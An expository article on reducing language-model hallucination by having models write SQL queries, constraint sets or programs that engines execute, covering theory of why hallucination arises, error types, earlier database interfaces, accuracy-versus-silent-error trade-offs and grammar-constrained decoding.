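# Reducing hallucination by having language models write formal models instead of answers

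## What counts as hallucination and what a formal intermediate model is

A language model is a computer program that reads and writes text, trained on a very large collection of documents. It usually responds to a question by direct answering, meaning that it states the answer itself, with or without writing out some reasoning first. The answer may contain a date, a court case or a step of arithmetic that the language model has made up, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce hallucination is to have the language model write a program, a database query or a list of constraints instead of an answer, and have conventional software compute the answer from that. This intermediate text, which is exact enough for software to execute, is the formal model, and the software that executes it is the engine. Engineers built similar question-answering systems in the 1960s and 1970s, using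 hand-written rules in place of a language model.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the language model's internal numbers until these probabilities fit the training documents. This procedure does not look up facts. "3 July" and "15 June" fit the grammar and style of a sentence about someone's birthday equally well, so if the documents never gave the date, the language model has little basis for assigning one a higher probability than the other.

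Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Their explanation compares writing with sorting. Take a set $V$ of valid strings and a set $E$ of plausible but erroneous ones. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a string as valid if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the sorter does badly, the writer must do badly too:

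$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the language model writes an error, and err$_{\text{sort}}$ is the sorter's error rate on an even mixture of valid and erroneous strings. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the sorter can only guess at a birthday missing from its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training documents appear exactly once, a language model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced that bound, and the later work extends it to prompts and "I don't know" replies.

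A language model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Later training could teach a language model to say so more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not because the usual tests reward guessing by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. Their analysis treats output as strings and does not depend on next-word prediction. Programs and queries are also strings, so the analysis gives no reason to expect a language model to write them without error.

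### Four kinds of error

Definitions of hallucination differ, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) shows how the choice of definition determines what a test measures. One common distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, and extrinsic ones, which that text neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the intrinsic kind with a summary in which the US drug regulator rejects an Ebola vaccine, although the regulator approves it in the source article. Its extrinsic example is the "Parisian Tiger", a nonexistent animal supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885. Another distinction is between truth about the world and agreement with the evidence at hand, since a true sentence in a summary may have no basis in the source documents.

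Fabrication is a more useful term here. It means content in an output that neither the input nor any trusted source supports, whether or not it is true. Fabrication looks different in a query than in an essay, and it also differs from bad reasoning, so four errors need separate names.

An *invented value* is a date, quantity, name or search term with no source. Kalai's three birthdays are invented values. They also occur in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, examined 4,602 incorrect queries by hand. One query about trading cards searches a column for "legal" where the database contains only "Legal", so no row can match. The queries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the list of error types is more useful than the frequencies.

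An *invented reference* is a name for something that does not exist, such as a table, a column or a function. Shen and colleagues found a call to `DIVIDE(a, b)`, which SQL does not have; it uses a slash for division. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) uses the term "phantom identifier" when a query reads from a table called `ORDERS_SUMMARY` that is not in the database, and *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) counts unknown tables and unknown columns among its categories. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), of the data-software company Cube, treat made-up structure rather than made-up facts as the characteristic hallucination in SQL, and they include column names, joins and filter values in that structure. The database usually rejects an unknown name. The result is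 a visible failure, meaning a crash, a refusal or a "cannot be determined", so the user knows there is no answer. But SQLite, a widely used database program, reads an unknown name in quotation marks as text and runs the query anyway, which can produce a silent error, meaning a wrong answer that looks right.

An *invented premise* is an assumption that the problem does not state and that the language model adds to reach an answer. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes language models that fill in missing information and answer the problem when they should have asked for it. This error is the hardest of the four to define precisely, because every reader supplies premises. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, together with the fact that Harry read *Walden*. It follows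 that Harry gains knowledge only if Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, and the text states neither. A reader can reasonably add those premises, but a language model that fills in a missing price in the same way has fabricated it.

An *invalid inference* is a conclusion that does not follow from what precedes it, whether or not anything was invented. Cheng and colleagues report that Macaw, a question-answering language model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" Calculation errors also count as invalid inferences. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) makes the same distinction by scoring each step separately for groundedness (whether it is true to the question and the evidence) and validity (whether it follows from the earlier steps or calculates correctly). The distinction matters because valid reasoning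 from an invented premise is easy to believe.

### Formal models and their engines

DeepSeek-V3 also failed at counting. When Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The Python expression `"DEEPSEEK".count("D")` always returns 1. That expression is a very small formal model. A formal model is a text in a language with fixed grammar and meaning, so an engine can compute a result from the text alone.

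Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, puts the idea in notation. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the formal model (Liang's term is "logical form") and $c$ the context, which may be a database or a body of mathematics. The answer is

$$y = [\![z]\!]_c$$

that is, the result of executing $z$ in $c$. For "What is the largest prime less than 10?" the formal model is $\max(\text{primes} \cap (-\infty, 10))$ and the answer is 7. Somebody could write the expression correctly without knowing the answer, and Liang takes this as the reason to separate understanding a question from knowing the facts. If $c$ is a sales database, the same $z$ gives a new and still correct $y$ after tomorrow's sales come in.

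Formal models come in several kinds, each with engines of its own.

| Kind | One-line example | Engine | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic program | `3 * 12 - 5` | Interpreter | A number, here 31 |
| SQL query | `SELECT phone FROM employees WHERE name = 'Thompson'` | Database | The matching entries |
| First-order theory | `∀x (Iron(x) → Metal(x))` | Theorem prover | Whether a given statement follows |
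| Constraint set | `A < B, C ≠ 1, A, B, C all different` | Constraint solver | An assignment that fits, or "no solution" |
| Planning domain | `drive(x, y)`: requires `at(x)`; afterwards `at(y)` and not `at(x)` | Planner | A sequence of actions that reaches a goal |
| Probabilistic program | `d1, d2 ~ die(6); observe d1 + d2 = 10; query d1 = 6` | Inference engine | A probability, here 1/3 |

A first-order theory is a set of statements about objects and their properties, using "for all" and "there exists". The line in the table means that everything made of iron is metal. A planning domain lists the available actions, what each requires and what each changes. The line for the probabilistic program describes rolling two dice, keeping only the rolls that total 10, and finding how often the first die shows a 6. Engines for probabilistic programs often estimate probabilities by random sampling,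 so their results repeat exactly only if the engine computes the probability directly instead of sampling or starts from the same random seed. The other engines in the table are deterministic, meaning the same formal model and data give the same answer.

### From question to answer

The method has three steps. In translation, the language model turns the question and any source text into a formal model. The engine then computes a result from it. In narration, a fixed template or another call to a language model puts the result into words for the user. Cheng and colleagues describe the same sequence for systems built around logic solvers, such as Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023.

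A translation is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the text. It can avoid all four errors and still be unfaithful. Suppose the question is about total sales but the query computes average sales. The query uses only columns and values that exist, and the database does the arithmetic correctly, but the result doesn't answer the question.

A small scheduling problem illustrates the steps. Three talks, A, B and C, fill slots 1 to 3 of a session. A comes before B, and C is not first. Is A first?

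The language model writes one variable per talk, whose value is the slot number, and then the constraints:

```
A, B, C ∈ {1, 2, 3}
A, B, C all different
A < B
C ≠ 1
A ≠ 1
```

The second line comes from the phrase "fill slots 1 to 3", because three talks can fill three slots only with one talk in each. The last line is the negation of the statement being tested, that A is first. It is included because a statement follows from a set of premises exactly when the premises and the statement's negation cannot all be true together. The solver will find an arrangement with A in a later slot if one exists, which would show that A need not be first. If none exists, A must be first.

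Three talks have six possible orders. The constraint that A precedes B leaves ABC, ACB and CAB, and the constraint on C removes CAB. Both remaining orders start with A, so the denial that A is first removes them too, and the solver returns "no solution". (A practical solver gets the same result by pruning whole groups of orders at once instead of listing them.) The narration might read: "Yes. A comes first in every order that meets the conditions." Narrating the result needs some care even in a case this small, because "no solution" here means "yes".

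Two further runs make the result safer. The first leaves out the last line to check that the premises have a solution, because contradictory premises would "prove" any statement. Here they do have one, ABC. The second replaces the denial with the statement itself, for questions whose answer might be no or might not follow from the premises. For the question "Is B second?", the solver finds ACB with the denial, B ≠ 2, and ABC with the statement, B = 2. Both are possible, so the correct reply is "cannot be determined". If only the denial were possible, the answer would be no.

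At no point in this procedure did the language model have to decide whether A is first.

### Techniques that look similar

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to the language model before it replies. The passages supply facts, but the language model still states the answer and can still hallucinate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses RAGTruth, a benchmark of retrieval-based output in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. Retrieval can also supply passages to a translation step, so the two techniques are easy to combine.

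In a written chain of reasoning, called chain-of-thought, the language model writes each step the way it writes everything else, and no software checks the steps. This is true even when the reasoning is correct, as in this solution to the scheduling problem: "C is not first, so A or B is; A precedes B; so A is first." Using logical notation does not by itself change this. Symbolic Chain-of-Thought, one of the methods in Cheng and colleagues' survey, uses a formal model but no engine. The language model translates a problem into logic and then carries out the deductions itself, with a further step to check the translation and the inferences.

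The boundary with tool use is less sharp. Many language models can call a calculator, a search engine or a solver partway through a reply and then write the rest freely. The final text may round the tool's result, misreport it or leave it out. In the method described here, the engine's result is the answer, and the narration only puts it into words. A pipeline that lets a language model narrate freely, without checking the text against the engine's output, is in practice tool use.

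JSON, a standard format for data in labelled fields, is the easiest to confuse with a formal model, because it is also written by a language model and passed to software. The output `{"A_first": true}` is valid JSON but may be a guess. Kalai's birthday prompt specified the format DD-MM, and all three wrong dates matched it. JSON contains a formal model if its fields hold constraints that a solver then works on, but if they hold the answer, the language model is still answering directly.

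### Before language models

Databases were the natural place to start because they already had exact query languages and engines to run them. *NLI4DB* (Liu and Xu, 2025) counts BASEBALL and LUNAR among the first systems to accept questions in English. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes LUNAR, which answered questions about the chemistry of moon rocks, and CHAT-80, which turned English into expressions of the logic-programming language Prolog. By the 1990s most such systems wrote an intermediate logical query before the database query, and one, TQA, turned its SQL back into English so that users could notice a misreading. The main weakness was the hand-written rules. For example, LADDER, a system of the late 1970s, needed a new grammar for every application. Research on semantic parsing, the general task of mapping sentences to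 logical forms, replaced many of these rules with learned ones. *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005) trained a parser on pairs such as "what states border Texas" and $\lambda x.\,\text{state}(x) \wedge \text{borders}(x, \text{texas})$, which denotes everything that is a state and borders Texas. On questions about US geography and job listings, over 95% of the logical forms it produced were entirely correct, and it got 79% of all the questions right. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) recounts that interest in formal representations faded when large pretrained language models began to do translation, summarisation and question answering without them.

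Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, asked which questions a machine could translate into database queries with a guarantee. Roughly, they called a question "semantically tractable" if it contains a word such as "what" or "which", if its meaningful words match tables, columns and values of the database one to one, and if those matches fit together grammatically. In "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", HP could be a company or a computer platform, but every word can be matched only if HP is the company. They proved that their system, PRECISE, finds every valid reading of a tractable question and no invalid one, provided that its lexicon and grammatical analysis are right. If two readings led to different queries, PRECISE asked the user to choose. It refused all other questions and requested a paraphrase. For example, it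 refused "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because "neighborhood" was not in its lexicon. Between 77.5% and 97% of the questions for three test databases were tractable, and PRECISE wrote no wrong query for any of them. Minock and Everling (2015), in *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE*, rebuilt the system from its published descriptions and got answers to only 162 of 448 geography questions, even after setting aside superlatives, averages and negations. None of the 162 was wrong. They add that a second version, built after a long discussion with Popescu, was doing much better, though they had not finished testing it. A language model is not restricted by such a lexicon, so it can write a query about neighborhoods even if the database has no data on them.

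## The argument that a narrower output leaves less room to fabricate

PRECISE avoided wrong queries by refusing every question it could not match to its lexicon. A system that translates with a language model accepts almost any question, so there must be another reason to expect fewer errors from it. The usual argument is that a query or a few constraints leave less room for made-up content than a paragraph does. This argument depends on at least six premises, and some can hold for a given system while others do not.

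1. *A restricted output has fewer places for unsupported content.* If this is false, the language model fabricates inside the formal model instead. It filters on an invented value or adds an invented premise, and the engine computes an exact result from it.
2. *Translating a question is easier than answering it.* If this is false, the language model mistranslates at least as often as it would have answered wrongly, and the engine cannot repair a bad translation.
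3. *The engine adds no errors of its own.* If this is false, even a faithful translation can lead to a wrong answer.
4. *Many of the remaining errors become visible.* If this is false, most bad translations run without complaint and produce silent errors. The pipeline is then worth having only if it gets more answers right.
5. *The language model does only the translating.* If this is false, it may work out an answer on the way and write a formal model that merely restates it. The engine then repeats a guess.
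6. *The result reaches the user unchanged.* If this is false, fabrication comes back after the engine has finished, for example when the narration reports "no solution" as "no" in a problem where it means "yes".

Only experiments can settle most of these, but learning theory explains why a language model fabricates some kinds of content much more than others.

### Why a query need not contain the birthday

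The inequality from Kalai and colleagues, $\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - |V|/|E| - \delta$, has a short proof, which follows the sorter's mistakes.

The sorter can accept an erroneous string. Half of its test consists of errors drawn evenly from $E$, so each erroneous string makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The sorter accepts a string only if the language model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that share. Each wrongly accepted string therefore adds more than twice as much to the language model's error rate as to the sorter's.

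The sorter can also reject valid strings. Suppose the rejected ones make up a share $r$ of the training text, and so $r/2$ of the test. A calibrated language model assigns rejected strings a total probability within $\delta$ of $r$. The valid strings among them account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $r - |V|/|E| - \delta$, is on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

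For a birthday that the training documents never mention, the bound is almost exact. Suppose the language model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter rejects all 364 wrong dates and the one valid date. The valid date makes up half the test, so the sorter's error rate is 1/2. Here $\delta$ is zero, and by the inequality the language model's error rate is at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

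The rule about facts seen once also has an exact form. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ the share of them whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. Let $|E_c|$ be the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If each right answer is random and independent of the others, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

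The formula builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. The correction terms matter for small samples. If a fifth of the examples are one-off birthdays, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% (less $\delta$) with a hundred million examples, but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about $\text{sr} + 13/\sqrt{N}$, so no one could prove a much higher lower bound in this setting.

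The query `SELECT birthday FROM people WHERE name = 'Adam Kalai'` contains no date. The birthday is an arbitrary fact, but it is stored in the database, so the language model doesn't have to predict it. The right query for anyone else differs only in the name, which the model can copy from the question. The model can therefore learn the pattern from documents that never mention Kalai. The theorem about one-off facts assumes that right answers follow no pattern, so it doesn't apply to these queries.

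The error rate can still be high even when a lower bound on it no longer applies, and the general inequality still covers queries. Guessing whether a column is called `birthday` or `date_of_birth` is not much better than guessing the date, unless the prompt lists the columns. The database must also contain the right date. If it has no row for Kalai, the query returns nothing, so the user at least learns that the data is missing.

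Databases can help even with facts that appear often in the training documents. Book and article titles recur in reference lists, CVs and publishers' pages, so few should appear only once, yet language models are known for inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the way a neural network stores titles may be to blame, and note that it is less reliable than a database. Their 2025 paper describes a system that never hallucinates. It answers from a list of stored questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is an engine with hardly any translator, and adding a language model to translate would let people ask questions that are not on the list but would also introduce translation errors.

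### What an engine can guarantee

An engine is sound if every result it returns follows from the formal model, and complete if it finds a result whenever one exists. The argument for separating the roles depends only on soundness, because a sound but incomplete engine sometimes returns no answer but does not return a wrong one.

Time limits are the most common reason for a missing answer. With twenty talks instead of three, the scheduling problem would have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. Even with pruning, no known method is fast on every problem of this kind, so practical systems stop the solver after a set time. A timeout is a visible failure only if the surrounding software reports it as one. In the scheduling problem, a badly written program that treats a ten-second timeout as "no solution", and so as "yes", would answer yes to every question the solver couldn't finish in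 time.

For some problems no time limit is long enough. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to show that any language model that always replies "stops" or "runs forever" must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with a lookup table and so solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. The same proof applies to a solver, since it covers anything a computer can run.

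A solver that may return "unknown" as a third reply can be right every time it gives a definite answer. Mohsin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination is inevitable, partly because of a more general theorem. For any list of language models that a computer can generate, they construct a set of true answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. In this construction, however, "I don't know" counts as a wrong output, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, also calls hallucinations inevitable in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, but because a language model learns from limited data and will sometimes have to guess. A system that is free to decline does not have to guess, and engines routinely decline.

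The choice of formal language affects how often the engine fails to stop. A plain SQL query on a finite database and a search over finitely many schedules always finish, given enough time and memory. In first-order logic, a complete theorem prover will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the premises, but it may run forever on one that does not. A Python program may also loop forever. A narrower language can express fewer questions, but it can guarantee that the engine will stop.

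Engines also have bugs. Solvers are large programs, and testers who feed them random problems have found that well-known ones sometimes accept contradictory constraints. Some results are easy to check independently. For example, anyone can confirm that the order ACB solves the scheduling problem by checking each condition. "No solution" is harder to confirm because it applies to every possible order, but some solvers write out a proof that a much smaller program can verify.

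More often, the engine correctly follows rules that are surprising. Python evaluates `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` as false because it stores these numbers in binary with rounding. `SELECT 1/2` returns 0 in SQLite and 0.5 in MySQL. A translation that overlooks such a rule is unfaithful, so the error belongs to the translation step. Wrong data are a separate problem, because a database will return a mistyped birthday just as the clerk entered it. With these cases set aside, the premise about the engine is probably the safest of the six, provided that the pipeline distinguishes "unknown" and "timed out" from "no".

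### When fewer right answers are better

The three steps of the pipeline have to succeed one after another. Let $T$ stand for a faithful translation, $C$ for a correct result from the engine and $N$ for a narration that reports it correctly. The chance that all three happen is

$$P(\text{right}) \;=\; P(T)\cdot P(C \mid T)\cdot P(N \mid T, C)$$

The bar means "given that", so the formula does not assume that the steps fail independently. If translation succeeds 90% of the time, the engine succeeds on 98% of correct translations, and the narration succeeds on 99% of correct engine results, the pipeline is right about 87% of the time. The true figure is a little higher, because a bad translation sometimes gives the right answer by luck. For example, a query that computes average sales instead of total sales is still correct if there was only one sale. This happens most often with yes/no questions,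 so a high score on a yes/no test is weak evidence of faithful translation.

If the engine and the narration never fail, the formula reduces to $P(T)$. Ignoring lucky answers, the pipeline then gets more questions right than direct answering only if the language model translates correctly more often than it answers correctly. But a pipeline can get fewer questions right and still be the better system. In an invented example with 100 questions, direct answering gets 80 right and 20 silently wrong, while the pipeline gets 78 right, fails visibly on 15 and is silently wrong on 7. A right answer scores one point, a visible failure zero and a silent error $-L$, which is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues analyse.

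| | Right | Visible failure | Silent error | Score, $L=0$ | $L=1$ | $L=3$ | $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Pipeline | 78 | 15 | 7 | 78 | 71 | 57 | 15 |

Direct answering scores $80 - 20L$ and the pipeline scores $78 - 7L$. The two are equal at $L = 2/13$, or about 0.15, so the pipeline is better when a silent error does more than about 15% as much harm as a right answer does good. Ordinary accuracy is the case $L = 0$, where direct answering ranks first.

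The break-even point changes if visible failures also count as losses. If somebody has to look up each missing answer by hand, and that effort counts as a loss of half the value of a right answer, the pipeline is better only when $L$ is above 0.73. The calculation also counts all silent errors as equally harmful, which may overstate the pipeline's advantage. People may be less likely to doubt a figure from a database than a sentence from a chatbot. If that made each of the pipeline's silent errors about three times as harmful, its advantage would disappear.

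Sending the 15 failed questions to direct answering is worthwhile only if it gets them right with a probability above $L/(1+L)$, the threshold that Kalai and colleagues derive for guessing. At $L = 3$ the threshold is 75%. Direct answering is right 80% of the time overall in the example, but questions that failed at the translation step are likely to be harder than average, so its accuracy on them could be below 75%.

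Real tests show the same conflict between accuracy and silent errors. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. However, o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

GPT-5-mini did this without a formal model, which is a problem for the argument because it shows that direct answering can also produce visible failures. Kalai and colleagues had four language models answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the answers and abstain if they disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%. A fair test of a pipeline should therefore compare it with direct answering that is allowed to abstain,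 not with the 80-and-20 system in the invented example.

An engine rejects a query that uses a nonexistent column, regardless of the language model's judgment. The consistency check is another judgment by the same language model, and two answers can agree because they contain the same mistake. Telling a language model the penalty for errors does not seem to be enough to make it abstain when it should. When the instructions set the equivalent of a 3-point or 9-point penalty for a wrong answer, all four language models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had left every question blank.

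### What the output may carry

If size were what mattered, a yes/no reply would be the safest output of all. Kalai and colleagues have a theorem for this case as well. Suppose each question has $C$ possible replies, exactly one of them right, and "I don't know" is not allowed. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\cdot \text{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest sorting error that any language model of the given type can reach. With two replies the factor is 1, so the error rate is at least opt. Their illustration is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that sees only the previous two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" both times, so it cannot tell the sentences apart, and it is wrong at least half the time. Having only two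 options does not help it at all.

The scheduling problem also illustrates this point, since the one-word answer "Yes" may be a guess, while the five lines of constraints don't state the answer at all. Length does add some risk, because one invented line can make the result wrong. If the language model added `B = 2`, the solver would report that B must be second, when the correct reply is "cannot be determined".

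Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, is a commercial test of very small outputs. It reads text but writes none. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) lists the three things it can return: the probability that a statement is true, a choice from up to 255 options, or a rating on a fixed scale. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that it "*can't* hallucinate". That is true almost by definition if hallucination means invented text. Jev cannot make up a court case, because the developer defines every possible output in advance. But a label can still contradict the input, for example if Jev marks a complaint as a refund request, and that is an intrinsic hallucination.

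Such mistakes are common enough to matter. According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe's own evaluation puts Jev's accuracy at 67.8% across four business workflows and 61.8% on invoices, where the best language model in the comparison reached 79.1%. The reference answers came from two other AI systems, so these figures measure agreement with those systems. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. It was right 97.5% of the time when it gave its choice a confidence of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it gave 0.6 to 0.7.

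Those confidence figures are still useful because software can send doubtful cases to a person, who can catch some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. How well this works depends on the data. Molas (2026) points out in *Jev can't be calibrated* that Jev gives the same message the same probability of being, for example, spam at every company, although the share of such messages that are spam may differ between companies. Each company can correct for this by adjusting the figures using its own labelled examples. Islam did this with 50 labelled messages and cut the calibration error by a third.

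Programs are the opposite case. A Python program is exact and an interpreter can run it, but it can hold anything that prose can. Suppose someone asks how old a town's bridge is, and neither the question nor any document gives the date. The language model could write:

```
built = 1867
print(2026 - built)
```

The interpreter returns 159, a correct subtraction that uses an invented date. In the extreme case, the program only prints an answer the language model has already reached. SQL also allows this, since `SELECT 159` is a valid query that reads no table. The birthday query was safe because its result came from a stored row. Some database systems enforce this by preventing any component that can fabricate from setting the returned value.

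The kind of content an output may contain therefore matters more than its length. A long query that can return only stored values leaves less room for fabrication than a one-word answer, while a two-line program whose constants the model chooses freely leaves as much room as an essay. Microsoft (2026) describes a pipeline that limits the content the language model may write. Ordinary software first copies every field whose true value is already in the input, and the model then makes only the decisions listed for it in a written register. The model never writes a record's severity, so it cannot invent one, and an automatic test confirms for every record that the severity in the output equals the severity in the input.

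Labels can be safe under the same conditions. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes an example from TypeSafe in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. Jev may still misclassify the message, but it cannot set the refund amount.

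## Confining the output to a grammar or a fixed vocabulary

The surest way to restrict an output is to do it during generation. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar or fall outside a given vocabulary. If the vocabulary lists only the columns that exist, the language model cannot write an invented one. Constrained decoding is therefore the strictest test of the first premise, that a restricted output has fewer places for unsupported content.

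### How a mask blocks an invented column

Suppose a database has a table called `orders` with two columns of amounts, `revenue` and `total_tax`. A grammar for queries that add up one column needs only two rules:

```
query  → SELECT SUM( column ) FROM orders
column → revenue | total_tax
```

Ordinary software copies the names in the second rule from the database, so they don't depend on the language model.

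Suppose someone asks for total sales. The language model has written `SELECT SUM(` and assigns probabilities to three candidates for the next token: 0.7 to `total`, 0.2 to `revenue` and 0.1 to `sales`. The software takes four steps before picking one.

1. It parses the text so far to find the current position in the grammar. Here a column name has to come next.
2. It works out which tokens are legal. `revenue` is a column name and `total` begins one, but no column name begins with `sales`.
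3. It applies a mask, which sets the probability of every illegal token to zero. The legal tokens keep 0.7 and 0.2.
4. It divides these by their sum, 0.9, so that they add up to 1 again. This step, renormalisation, gives `total` 0.78 and `revenue` 0.22.

If the software picks `total`, the language model might next give 0.95 to `_sales` and 0.05 to `_tax`. The table has no column called `total_sales`, so the mask removes `_sales` and `_tax` gets a probability of 1. The language model cannot write `total_sales`, although that was by far its most probable column.

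The finished query is `SELECT SUM(total_tax) FROM orders`, which adds up the wrong column. Without the mask, the query would probably have used `total_sales`, and the database would have rejected it with an error message. In this case, the mask leads to a wrong total with no error message. Listing the columns in the prompt reduces this risk, because the language model then gives more probability to the real names.

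A general SQL grammar accepts any well-formed word as a table or column name, so it can't rule out names that aren't in the database. Arjmandi (2026), in *GRID*, describes a commercial system that adds the names from the database to the grammar. In one example, a user may read the tables `employees`, `employees_public` and `orders`. After `FROM emplo`, the token `yees` is legal, but `yer` is not, because no permitted table begins with `employer`. The system also enforces permissions, so `sal` is illegal directly after `FROM` because this user may not read the database's `salaries` table.

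### Exact masks and dead ends

Let $L$ be the set of legal texts and $w$ the text so far. An exact mask lets through the tokens

$$M(w) = \{\,t : wt \text{ is the beginning of some text in } L\,\}$$

and allows the language model to stop only when $w$ is itself in $L$. A mask is sound if it lets through nothing outside $M(w)$, and complete if it blocks nothing inside it. An unsound mask can let through an invented name, or lead to a dead end where no legal token is left. An incomplete mask can block the right query.

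Dead ends occur in practice. One database that Arjmandi used has a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the grammar's rule for column names did not allow parentheses, so the language model could begin the name but had no allowed token to finish it. This happened within the first 100 queries, and GRID now checks every name against the rule before starting.

Earlier systems were less exact. According to Arjmandi, PICARD (2021) pioneered the approach for SQL by parsing several candidate continuations as the language model wrote them and discarding those that failed to parse. SynCode (2024) builds masks from a grammar but looks only a limited distance ahead.

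### Why the mask changes which output is most likely

A mask acts on one token at a time, and the effect on whole outputs is easy to miss. Let $P(Y)$ be the probability that the language model gives to an output $Y$ without a mask, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the legal tokens at step $t$ of that output. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that the masked probability of a legal output is

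$$P_C(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

and that illegal outputs get zero. In the sales example, assume that everything after the column name is certain. The query with `revenue` has $P = 0.2$ and a single $Z$ of 0.9, so its masked probability is 0.22. The query with `total_tax` has $P = 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ and two factors, 0.9 and 0.05, so its masked probability is 0.78. The language model rated `revenue` almost six times as likely as `total_tax`, but the mask makes `total_tax` more than three times as likely as `revenue`. At the first step the mask cannot take into account that nearly everything the language model would write after `total` is illegal.

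Nguyen and colleagues conclude that masking never lowers the chance of the right answer if that answer is legal and the prompt stays the same. The formula supports this, because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. In the example, masking raises the chance of the right query from 20% to 22%, but it also raises the chance of a silent error from 3.5% to 78%. Accuracy alone does not reflect the increase in silent errors.

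Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to keep the language model's own ranking of the legal outputs. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give its target as

$$P_G(Y) \propto P(Y) \quad \text{for } Y \text{ in } L$$

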